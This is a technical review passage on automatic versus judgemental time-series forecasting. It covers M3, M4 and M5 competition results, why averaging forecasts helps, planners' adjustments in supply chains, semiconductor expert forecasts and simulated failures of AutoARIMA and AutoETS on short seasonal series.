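Much of the evidence on automatic and hand-built ARIMA models came from the same 111 series. Later competitions used thousands, too many to model by hand. At an hour per series, the 100,000 series of the M4 competition would have taken one analyst about 50 years of full-time work. Contestants therefore entered automatic pipelines, in which a program transformed the data, chose the model and calculated the forecasts.

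Testing on many series makes it easier to tell a good method from a lucky one. If two methods are equally good, the share of series on which one beats the other has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points with 111 independent series, but only 0.9 with 3,003. Contestants submit their forecasts before they know the outcomes, so they cannot pick the method that happens to suit the test period.

A competition reveals much less about what a person could add by studying one series closely. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis and colleagues point out that the M competitions concealed the nature and history of the series. They think this may have favoured averages of several methods over models selected for each series.

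### M3 and its reruns

*The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) describes a contest on 3,003 series, most of them yearly, quarterly or monthly, in which several commercial packages took part. *R vs Autobox vs ForecastPro vs …* (R-bloggers, 2015), a repost of an article by Hyndman, lists the packages' recalculated scores. Hyndman also ran his own R functions, ets and auto.arima, on the same data.

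| Method | Source of forecasts | sMAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | M3 entry | 12.8 | 1.39 |
| Average of ets and auto.arima | Later run | 12.8 | 1.40 |
| ForecastPro | M3 entry | 13.1 | 1.47 |
| ets | Later run | 13.1 | 1.43 |
| ForecastX | M3 entry | 13.1 | 1.42 |
| auto.arima | Later run | 13.6 | 1.45 |
| ForecastPro, ARIMA models only | M3 entry | 13.7 | 1.54 |
| Autobox, three entries | M3 entries | 13.8 to 15.5 | 1.51 to 1.69 |

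ForecastPro had two entries, one limited to ARIMA and one that could also use other methods, and the second had an sMAPE about 5% lower. Autobox, an automatic Box-Jenkins program, had three entries where most contestants had one, and even its best had a higher sMAPE than the ARIMA-only ForecastPro entry.

The automatic Box-Jenkins (ARIMA) entry was less accurate than Theta at both short and long horizons. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reports one-step errors of 8.4% for Theta, 9.2% for ARIMA and 10.5% for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. At 18 steps, the errors are 18.2%, 19.3% and 20.7%. ARIMA achieved only about 60% of Theta's improvement over the naive forecast.

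Other software produced similar results. In EViews' *Automatic Forecasting of the M3 Data* (2015), exponential smoothing beat ARIMA on a slight majority of series, and the average of the two was more accurate than either. EViews was slightly more accurate than the R functions, and the company attributes this partly to its ARIMA program's test for whether to take logarithms.

The Census Bureau's X-13ARIMA-SEATS was less reliable. When Free Range Statistics' *X13-SEATS-ARIMA as an automated forecasting tool* (2015) ran it with nearly default settings, it failed to produce a model for 412 of the 3,003 series. Sometimes it chose the wrong order of differencing, and sometimes it could not estimate trading-day effects from a short series. On the remaining series it did slightly worse than auto.arima on the MASE and slightly better on percentage errors. The test substituted auto.arima's forecasts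 wherever X-13 failed, so the overall scores overstate X-13's performance. Averaging the two programs' forecasts still gave lower errors than either program alone.

Mélard and Pasteels (2000) report that their M3 entry, TSE-AX, had trouble with outliers near the end of a series. If the last value is unusually high, a program has no later data to show whether the series has moved to a new level. Njimi and Mélard found that on yearly data both TRAMO and an improved TSE-AX appeared to beat the original M3 contestants, but they caution that they ran the programs after the outcomes were public, which is also true of all the other reruns.

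### M4 and the OWA score

The M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000 series, with frequencies from hourly to yearly. It ranked methods by their overall weighted average (OWA), which compares each method's errors with those of Naive 2, the naive forecast applied after seasonal adjustment:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right)$$

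Both measures are averages over all the series. An OWA of 0.90 means the method's errors averaged 10% below those of Naive 2 across the two measures.

Makridakis and colleagues ran the main automatic methods on the M3 and M4 data. The OWA values below are calculated from their rounded averages and can differ slightly from the official scores, which weight series and horizons differently.

| Method | M4 sMAPE (%) | M4 MASE | M4 OWA | M3 OWA |
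|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA (second place in M4) | 11.8 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 12.3 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ARIMA | 12.7 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Theta | 12.4 | 1.30 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| ETS | 12.8 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Naive 2 | 13.5 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ARIMA, Theta and ETS were almost equally accurate on M4. Makridakis and colleagues write that ARIMA models, once programs selected them by Akaike's criterion, were more accurate than exponential smoothing in both M3 and M4, but their figures support this only for M4.

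Combinations did better than any of the three. According to INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The official benchmark, Comb, was itself an average of simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) report in *The M4 competition* that only 16 methods beat Comb, and that the winner's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's.

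### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose one method forecasts 90, another forecasts 106, and the outcome is 100. The errors are −10 and 6, while the average forecast of 98 is off by only 2. For any two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ of an outcome $y$,

$$\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(f_1-y)^2+(f_2-y)^2}{2} - \left(\frac{f_1-f_2}{2}\right)^2$$

In the example this is $68 - 64 = 4$. When both forecasts are too high, the gain is smaller. For forecasts of 104 and 110, the squared error of the average is $58 - 9 = 49$. The squared error of the average never exceeds the average of the two squared errors, and the reduction is larger when the forecasts disagree more.

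This guarantees only that the average does at least as well as picking one of the two methods at random. To beat the better method, the two must be similarly accurate and make different mistakes. If both are unbiased, the second has errors $r$ times as large as the first, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has a lower mean squared error than the better method when

$$r^2 + 2\rho r < 3$$

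If two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts can beat both only when the weaker method's errors are at most 11% larger than the other's. ETS and ARIMA were close enough in accuracy on M4 for their average to beat both.

One very bad method can make a simple average of forecasts much less accurate. In *Do we need Experts for Time Series Forecasting?*, Lemke and Gabrys combined off-the-shelf methods on 111 monthly business series from a competition for neural networks. With fixed settings, one method, a fourth-degree polynomial extrapolation, had a one-step sMAPE of 218%, and the simple average of all the methods had one of 50%. Excluding the 20% of methods with the worst recent record reduced the average's error to 15.7%, about the same as ARIMA alone.

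### The two leading M4 entries

The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, joined exponential smoothing to a recurrent neural network, which reads a series step by step and carries information forward. For seasonal data it worked roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the level and seasonal factors of each series by exponential smoothing, with separate smoothing weights for every series.
2. Divide the recent values by the level and seasonal factors, which puts all series on a common scale.
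3. Use a neural network trained on many series to predict the future values on that scale.
4. Multiply the predictions by the level and seasonal factors to get the forecasts.

For instance, with a level of 104.4, a January factor of 0.9 and a network output of 1.03, the forecast is $104.4 \times 0.9 \times 1.03 = 96.8$. Training adjusted the smoothing weights and the network together. The network took over predicting the trend, which is often too faint in a single short series to estimate well.

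Second place went to FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues at Monash University, which learned how to weight standard methods. Its designers held back the end of each training series, forecast it with nine methods, including auto.arima, ETS and Theta, and recorded the errors. They then trained a set of decision trees to turn features of a series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, into weights that made the combined error small. For a new series, the program calculates the features, runs all nine methods and takes the weighted average of their forecasts. MetaARIMA uses similar features but selects a single model.

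Learning the weights brought a moderate gain, with FFORMA's OWA about 4% below that of the plain average of ETS and ARIMA. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos note in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (2020) that the two leading entries were also similar in accuracy to the median of four statistical methods.

FFORMA also improved the prediction intervals. According to *Forecasting in social settings*, FFORMA's 95% intervals contained an average of 94.5% of outcomes in the 1982 and M3 data, while the coverage of the automatic ETS and ARIMA intervals fell as low as 76.8%.

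### M5: retail sales

Contestants in the M5 competition of 2020 had to forecast daily sales at ten Walmart stores over 28 days. The forecasts covered 30,490 product-store series and 12,350 totals, such as the sales of a department or a state. Contestants also received data on prices, holidays and the days when stores accepted food benefits.

The strongest benchmark in the M5 competition was an automatic program that chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. Of 5,507 teams, only 415 (7.5%) beat it, and 52% failed to beat even the naive forecast. However, 2,939 teams submitted nothing in the final month, so at most 16% of the 2,568 that did submit then beat the benchmark. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, suggests that many teams may have lost interest, but adds that plugging together a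 machine-learning pipeline was evidently not enough.

The winner, a South Korean undergraduate named YeonJun Im, had an error 22.4% below the benchmark's. Im used LightGBM, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. He trained 220 models on groups of series, such as all the products in one store or department, and averaged the forecasts of six of them for each series. Nearly all the top 50 teams whose methods are known also trained models across many series.

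An example shows why this can help. Suppose a product sells two units a day with a standard deviation of 1.4, and a holiday raises sales by 10%, or 0.2 units. Five years of data contain five such holidays, so an estimate from that product alone has a standard error of about 0.6, too large to detect the effect. If 3,049 products share the effect and their random variations are independent, the standard error of their average falls to about 0.01.

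A shared effect also matters most in the totals, because random errors in individual products partly cancel there, while a missed holiday affects every product. Consistent with this, the winner's error was 53% below the benchmark's for total sales, but only 3% below it for individual products in individual stores. The score gave each of 12 levels of aggregation equal weight, so the 154 series at the nine highest levels counted for three-quarters of it. They also accounted for about 94% of the winner's improvement. Counting all series equally, Kolassa found that the winner beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of them.

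Training a model across series did not by itself guarantee accurate forecasts. Among the organisers' own benchmarks, a single neural network trained on all products had an error only 2% lower than separate networks, and a single random forest had an error 5% higher than separate ones. All four did much worse than exponential smoothing. The leading teams also used information that the winning benchmark lacked. Adding food-benefit days and special events to an exponential smoothing model of total sales cut its error in forecasting that total by 26%. Makridakis and colleagues did not separate the contributions of shared training, extra variables and non-linear models.

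Earlier failures of machine learning support the view that the amount of suitable data matters. On 1,045 monthly M3 series, Makridakis and colleagues found that machine-learning methods fitted to each series separately did worse than the statistical methods at every horizon. Each of those series had at most 126 observations, while M5 had thousands of related series with more than five years of daily data.

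Automatic ARIMA did badly in M5. Fitting it to each product and adding up the forecasts gave an error of 0.908, compared with 0.671 for exponential smoothing and 0.847 for the seasonal naive forecast. For total sales, its error was almost as large as that of methods without seasonality. The weekly pattern was obvious in total sales, but it was probably too weak in many individual products for the program to include it.

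Kolassa doubts that the benchmark would do so well at other retailers, because Walmart relies little on promotions, which exponential smoothing cannot anticipate. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* found only minor differences between the M5 series and those of two grocery chains, so the results may carry over to some other retailers. Better forecasts may not change what a shop orders. Kolassa points out that if a store has no stock and must order in packs of eight, it will place the same order whether the forecast is four units or six. At one European retailer, only 168 of 929 products came in packs of one.

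### Choosing a model or avoiding the choice

Programs such as auto.arima automate the choice of one model for each series. Averaging the ETS and ARIMA forecasts removes the need to pick one of them, and training one model across all products replaces thousands of separate choices with a few.

In a study by Fildes and Petropoulos, cited by Makridakis and colleagues, knowing the best model for each series in advance would have cut errors by up to 30% compared with using the best single method for every series. But past data are an unreliable guide to which model will be best. In M5, 672 teams made at least one submission that would have beaten the exponential smoothing benchmark, but 257 of them ended up with a different submission as their final entry. Im had two types of model, one more accurate on average in his tests and the other more stable, and averaged them rather than choosing one.

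Averaging methods instead of choosing between them works less well when one is clearly better. In M5, the average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA had an error of 0.723, worse than the 0.671 of exponential smoothing alone. These figures come from a table in Makridakis and colleagues' paper, although they state the opposite in the text. ARIMA's errors were 35% larger than those of exponential smoothing, so by the formula above, the average could have beaten exponential smoothing only if the correlation between the two methods' errors had been below about 0.43.

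Someone also has to decide which methods to combine and how to measure success. The M5 runner-up's error was 21% below the benchmark's on the official score, but it beat the benchmark on only 6.7% of individual series. Kolassa traces this to forecasts in whole units, which are a poor estimate of average sales for a product that sells once every few days.

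## People choosing models and correcting forecasts

A person can improve on an automatic forecast by choosing a better model from the same data, or by adjusting the forecast for something the data do not contain, such as a promotion planned for next month. The early contests between experts and ARIMA programs mainly tested model choice. Companies do a lot of both. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) surveyed 149 forecasters, most of them American, and found that a quarter of their forecasts came from statistical methods alone, a quarter from judgement alone, and half from a combination of the two.

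### Choosing a model by eye

Most large forecasting packages let the user overrule the automatic choice of model. Managers often do, partly because a program may switch models from one month to the next and change the shape of the forecasts for no reason they can see. In *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models* (2018), Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues reported what they believed was the first test of how well people make this choice.

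The 693 people who completed the experiment included 487 students and 90 practitioners. Each worked through the same 32 monthly series from the M3 competition, with five years of data visible and a sixth held back. They chose among four exponential smoothing models, with or without a damped trend and with or without seasonality. Half the participants picked a model from a list and could see each model's forecasts. The others ticked boxes to indicate whether the series had a trend and whether it was seasonal, and the software plotted the matching model's forecasts. Nobody knew what the series measured, so knowledge of a product or an industry could not help.

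The researchers picked the series so that AIC chose the most accurate model for exactly half of them. This was generous to AIC, which managed it for only 36% of all 1,428 monthly M3 series. These are the average errors over the held-back year:

| Source of the forecast | MAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 24.5 | 1.10 |
| Model with the lowest AIC | 24.6 | 0.97 |
| Person choosing from the list | 23.5 | 1.03 |
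| Person ticking the boxes | 23.3 | 0.98 |
| Average of all four models | 22.0 | 0.99 |
| Average of the two models with the lowest AIC | 23.1 | 0.92 |
| Average of AIC's choice and a person's | 22.9 | 0.93 |
| Average weighted by the choices of five people | 21.7 | 0.90 |

People who ticked boxes did about as well as AIC on the MASE. They did better than AIC on percentage errors, but AIC was a weak benchmark there because it did no better than a random choice.

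People chose the worst of the four models less often than AIC did. Avoiding the worst model can matter more than finding the best one. Suppose the four models' errors on each series are 10, 11, 12 and 20. Picking the best model half the time and the worst half the time gives an average error of 15, while always picking the second best gives 11.

The likely reason is that people judge the forecast itself. AIC depends only on past data, so it can select a model whose forecasts for the coming year look implausible on a chart. AIC selected a model with a trend for only seven of the 32 series, although such a model gave the best forecasts for 14. Participants chose one about half the time. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected people to extend the series in their minds and reject any forecast that did not fit. They did not test this explanation directly, but participants did about as well when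 they saw only the forecasts as when they also saw the fit to past data and the AIC values.

People chose seasonal models too often. Those who used the list chose one 65% of the time, though a seasonal model was best for only 44% of the series. The share fell to 57% with the boxes, where the software also showed plots of the trend and seasonality.

Averaging the forecasts from a person's chosen model and the model with the lowest AIC changes the result only when the two models differ, and then it limits the error from the worse choice. The average had a lower MASE than AIC alone for 90% of participants. It also reduced the differences between people: among those who ticked boxes, MASE ranged from 0.88 to 1.20 before averaging and from 0.86 to 1.00 after. But averaging the two models with the lowest AIC worked equally well without anyone's judgment, so most of this gain probably came from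 the averaging. Groups of five did better still. Each model was weighted by the share of the group that chose it, so a three-to-two split gave weights of 60% and 40%.

Practitioners did little better than students, which fits Carbone's 1983 finding that technical expertise added little. The standard deviation of the MASE was 0.03 between people and 0.56 between series. This limits the experiment's conclusions, since testing more participants would not show how they would do on another 32 series.

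The participants took about half an hour. At that speed, one person would need 39 working weeks to choose models for 100,000 products, which Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) consider a realistic number for a large retailer. Petropoulos and his co-authors therefore recommend judgemental selection only for products that are both important and hard to forecast.

### Company knowledge in the M2 competition

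Critics of the 1982 competition had objected that forecasters in practice know more about a series than its past values. The organisers responded with a second competition, M2, in which forecasters could use such knowledge (Makridakis, Chatfield and colleagues, 1993, *The M2-competition*). They gave five forecasters six macroeconomic series and 23 series from four companies. The forecasters could ask the companies for anything they thought relevant, such as news of a machine breakdown, a competitor's strike or a price increase. They forecast 15 months ahead, received the outcomes a year later and then forecast again.

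The extra information made little or no difference to accuracy compared with the earlier studies. With only 29 series, the competition could have detected only a large benefit. The forecasters were also outsiders. They had to put their questions through an intermediary, and the companies disguised their data by multiplying each series by a constant, according to MOFC's *M2 competition*, a page by the organisers. Chatfield, one of the participants, praised the design but thought the forecasters still had too little access to the companies. The competition had two rounds, so the forecasters had only one chance to learn from their mistakes.

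### Adjustments in four supply chains

For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. For each, they had the software's forecast, the final forecast after any change, and the actual sales. The forecasts were for one month ahead at the manufacturers and one week ahead at the retailer. They left out products that sold fewer than ten units.

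The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. Staff from sales, marketing, production and forecasting usually agreed on the changes in a meeting, and at the drug company 17 such meetings took about 80 person-hours a month.

The table shows the absolute percentage errors of the forecasts they changed. The means leave out the most extreme 2%.

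| Change | Number | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 46.9 | 26.6 |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 32.1 | 64.9 |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 25.0 | 20.9 | 40.9 | 28.5 |

Downward changes improved accuracy on every measure. Upward changes by the manufacturers reduced the median error but raised the mean, so a minority must have made the forecasts much worse. The mean exaggerates the difference between the two directions, because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high has no such limit and is off by 300% if it predicts 200 units and the product sells 50.

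Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' changes lowered the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. The figures in the table imply that a ban on upward changes would have raised this gain to about 9 points, averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain with the ban at more than 20 points, but that is the gain on the downward changes alone.

Whether a change was in the right direction does not depend on the error measure. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 34% were in the wrong direction, meaning sales were lower than the software had forecast. Among downward changes, the share was 28%. A change in the right direction can still increase the error if it goes too far. If a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650, the error falls only if sales exceed 625. With sales of 610, it rises from 10 to 40.

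The planners overcorrected mainly when they raised forecasts. Before the manufacturers' upward changes, the software's forecasts were typically 10% too low, so planners were right to raise them, but afterwards they were typically 9% too high. Downward changes turned forecasts that were typically 14% too high into ones that were 2% too low. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, the published version of the study, attribute this pattern to a general bias towards optimism. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that it reflects the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. A third of the next month's changes were in the wrong direction, which should seldom have happened if planners had instead expected the right effect a month too early.

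The retailer's figures are weaker evidence of optimism. Its upward changes doubled the error, and 83% of them left the forecast too high, but the researchers learned that the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. A planner might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 for this reason, so comparing the 550 with actual sales would be unfair. However, the retailer called these figures forecasts and had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, so other managers could easily take them for expected sales. Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to forecast the most likely demand first and add the safety margin separately.

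### Small changes and large ones

Many of the planners' changes to forecasts were tiny. Fildes and Goodwin had the impression that some planners wanted to show they were doing their job, and a consultant told them that people in meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early, before they tire. Planners also found a reason for almost every movement in a sales graph, including random ones.

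Large changes were more often in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size, which for the manufacturers was 20% for upward changes and 14% for downward ones:

| Share in the right direction | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

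These percentages set an upper limit on the benefit. A change of size $a$ in the wrong direction always increases the absolute error by $a$, and a change in the right direction reduces it by at most $a$. If a share $p$ of changes are in the right direction, the average reduction is therefore at most

$$p\,a - (1-p)\,a = (2p-1)\,a$$

If 55% of increases are in the right direction, as at the manufacturers, raising forecasts by 5% can reduce the average error by at most 0.5% of the forecast. If 74% are, raising forecasts by 50% could reduce it by up to 24% of the forecast. The actual gains are smaller because many changes overshoot.

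Fildes and Goodwin explain the difference by arguing that large changes take courage, because senior managers will notice if they fail, so planners make them only when they have good information. However, the upward bias also grew with the size of the change, and Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos cite a study by Trapero and others in which experts reduced the error only when their changes were not too large.

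Planners can limit the harm from a bad correction by making only half the change. This halves the added error when the change is in the wrong direction. It also makes an improvement more likely: raising a forecast from 600 to 625 improves it whenever sales exceed 612.5, while raising it to 650 helps only if sales exceed 625. The drawback is a smaller gain when the planner was right. Petropoulos and colleagues cite work by Franses and Legerstee in which the average of the model's forecast and the expert's version was more accurate than either.

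### Semiconductor experts and one month of data

An expert's advantage may come from better judgement or simply from newer data. A study of the semiconductor market shows how much newer data can matter. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, gathers experts from chip companies every May and November to forecast sales for the quarter. These experts know about orders, contracts and new products that no public series contains. *Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) compared 11 of these forecasts, made between 2018 and 2023, with automatic forecasts in 110 product categories.

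In the first test, the programs had data up to the end of the previous quarter, the latest official figures available to the experts. But the experts meet in the middle of the quarter, when they probably know their own companies' sales for its first month. In a second test, the programs also had the industry's figures for that month, which WSTS publishes together with the forecasts. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the experts' error.

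| Method | MAPE, first test | Squared error, first test | MAPE, second test | Squared error, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto.arima | 1.14 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| ETS | 1.09 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 1.10 | 1.79 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian process regression | 1.13 | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 1.28 | 2.49 | 0.79 | 1.25 |

The experts beat every method in the first test. In the second, ARIMA and ETS had percentage errors almost 40% lower than the experts'. They also did better than the random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

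One month can make this much difference because errors accumulate. If monthly sales follow a random walk with independent shocks of variance $\sigma^2$, the first month's shock affects all three months of the quarter, the second month's affects two and the third's only one. The error in the quarterly total then has a variance of

$$(3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma^2 = 14\sigma^2$$

Once the first month is known, $5\sigma^2$ remains, a fall of 64%. The squared errors of auto.arima and ETS fell by 58%.

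The second test slightly favours the programs, because the experts had to finish their forecasts before the industry's figures came out. A fair comparison lies between the two tests. The 110 categories are also not independent, since some are totals of others, and there were only 11 meetings. Even so, the results suggest that the experts' lead in the first test owed a lot to what they already knew about the current quarter.

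Steinmeister and Pauly also expected experts to do better on short series, where programs have little data to learn from. They found no such advantage. However, even the newest category had two years of data before the first forecast, so the study does not cover products with almost no history.

### When a correction pays

A correction is most clearly justified when the forecaster knows of a specific event that the series cannot reflect. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people improved forecasts by allowing for a sales promotion, if the information was reliable and random variation did not hide the effect. Without such information, people tended to see patterns in noise and make the forecast worse. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making changes even when the screen showed that the changes were costing them money. If the new information is just a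 more recent sales figure, as in the semiconductor study, it is better to give it to the program.

Planners should also make few enough corrections that they can examine each one. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) still describes adjusting statistical forecasts by judgement as common practice, so planners still lose time to small changes.

A record of earlier corrections makes it easier to judge the size of a new one. Suppose planners added a total of 600 units to the software's forecasts for five past promotions, but sales exceeded the software's forecasts by only 360. The planners have been overestimating the effect, so if they now want to add 200 units for a similar promotion, 120 would be a better figure. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) lists this kind of statistical correction as an alternative to averaging the two forecasts. At the retailer,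 even the previous week's error would have helped, because after upward changes about 57% of that error reappeared in the next forecast, other things being equal.

A record of forecast adjustments needs to include the reason for each change, so that planners can compare one promotion with another. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

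Some recent systems have a language model correct the forecast and record the corrections as part of the procedure. In *JudgeCast* (2026), the model rates the expected effect of each outside variable on a five-point scale from strongly downward to strongly upward. It then sets the size of the change based on its judgements and changes in earlier periods. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) restricts the model to a fixed set of changes and requires supporting evidence for each. These restrictions are meant to avoid the bias and undocumented changes that earlier researchers found among human planners.

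## Where automatic selection goes wrong

Planners can correct an automatic forecast sensibly only if they know when the program is likely to be wrong. Forecasting competitions are little help because nobody knows what process generated a real product's sales, so a large error could come from a bad model or from bad luck. In a simulation, the researchers choose the process. Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 7,200 series from nine known processes to compare classical methods with TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained forecasting model, and their results can be used to trace how the classical programs fail.

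### Nine processes and four lengths

| Process | How the series arises | Family that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | Coefficient 0.7 | ARIMA |
| ARMA(1,1) | Coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 | ARIMA |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, drift 0.3 | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ARIMA | $(1,0,0)(1,1,0)_{12}$, coefficients 0.6 and 0.5 | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ETS | ETS(A,A,A), weights 0.3, 0.01 and 0.2 | ETS |
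| Level break | Slowly drifting level that jumps by 20 | Neither |
| Saturating growth | S-shaped curve from 20 to 200 | Neither |
| Intermittent demand | 30% chance of an order, average size 5 | Neither |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | Coefficient 0.6, changing variance | ARIMA, for the mean only |

Each process produced 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), and every method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods were StatsForecast's AutoARIMA, AutoETS and Theta with default settings, the plain average of those three forecasts, and the seasonal naive forecast. They all received the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the series values. For the seven non-seasonal processes, the seasonal naive forecast is the same as the ordinary naive forecast.

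Ebrahim and El-Kotory fixed the processes, methods and tests in a written protocol before they produced any forecasts. They kept the protocol in their own archive, which they published a day later, so outsiders cannot confirm that it was written before the forecasts.

The next table divides each method's average MASE by that of the best method for the same process and length.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst occurred |
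|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
| Average of the three | 1.11 | 3.00 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 values |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | Saturating growth, 48 values |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 values |

AutoARIMA was usually close to the best method, but every classical method had, in at least one case, an error 2.2 or more times the lowest. The protocol did not include this worst-case ratio, which depends on which methods are compared.

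### Two years of monthly data

Most of the large failures involve the two seasonal processes. These are the average MASE values:

| Process and length | Seasonal naive | Theta | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | Average of the three | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA, 24 | 1.03 | 4.15 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 3.08 | 1.32 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 48 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 96 | 1.01 | 2.91 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
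| Seasonal ARIMA, 200 | 1.05 | 4.16 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.70 | 1.16 |
| Seasonal ETS, 24 | 1.14 | 3.15 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 2.47 | 1.15 |
| Seasonal ETS, 48 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Seasonal ETS, 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Seasonal ETS, 200 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With 24 months of data from an ETS process, AutoETS's error was 2.7 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, although the true model was among its candidates. It chose simple exponential smoothing for all 200 series, so its forecasts were flat even though the data had a strong seasonal pattern.

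The likely cause is the small-sample penalty in AICc. The true model, ETS(A,A,A), has 17 parameters: three smoothing weights, a starting level and slope, 11 free seasonal terms and the error variance. On 24 values the correction is

$$\frac{2 \times 17 \times 18}{24-17-1} = 102$$

compared with 1.2 for simple exponential smoothing. With the ordinary AIC penalty included, the seasonal model starts 129 points behind. The fit term is $n \log \hat\sigma^2$, so to win, the model would have to reduce the estimated error variance by a factor of $e^{129/24}$, or more than 200. A seasonal model without a trend needs a factor of about 31. In the simulated series, the seasonal swing makes the one-step error variance of a non-seasonal forecast only about five times that of the true model. Overfitting 14 coefficients to 24 values might make that look like 12, which is still far too little.

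The software's rules are consistent with this explanation for ETS but not for ARIMA. *R/ets.R*, the source of R's automatic ETS function, excludes seasonal models only if the series is no longer than one cycle or the cycle is longer than 24 periods. At 24 months the program therefore fits seasonal models and chooses among the candidates by AICc. In *R/newarima2.R*, fixed limits exclude every seasonal ARIMA model at this length before the program scores any model. The model choices fit both rules. On the seasonal ARIMA series, AutoETS picked a seasonal model 17 times out of 200, which a fixed ban would have prevented, while AutoARIMA never did. R's own functions made similar choices.

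AutoARIMA still did much better than AutoETS on these short series, probably because a non-seasonal ARIMA model can imitate a smooth cycle. The rule

$$z_t = 1.73\,z_{t-1} - z_{t-2}$$

reproduces a 12-month sine wave exactly, and the simulated seasonal patterns began as sine waves. AutoARIMA most often chose models with two to four autoregressive terms. On sales with a single sharp peak in December, this would work less well.

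The comparison also depends on whether the seasonal period is known in advance. In a later version of the experiment, the classical methods used a 12-month cycle only if a statistical test detected one, and the test needed at least three years of data. On 24 months of seasonal ARIMA data, the error of the seasonal naive forecast rose from 1.09 to 4.26, while AutoARIMA's stayed at 2.30. A person who knows that ice cream sells in summer can use the seasonal naive forecast after one year, but a program can do so only if it is given the period.

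No fixed length guarantees that a series is long enough for a seasonal model. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, give bare minimums for three kinds of model but warn that noisy data need more. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* likewise finds no justification for the common minimum of 30 observations. Describing the seasonal pattern with a few sine and cosine terms, as R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series* suggests, reduces the data needed. A single pair takes two coefficients instead of 11, but it can only describe a smooth yearly wave. A five-parameter model that uses one pair has an AICc correction of only 3.3 on 24 values. Leonard (2007), in *Forecasting Short Seasonal Time Series Using Aggregate and Analogous Series*, recommends taking the pattern from similar products or from the total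 of a product group.

### The cost of choosing the orders

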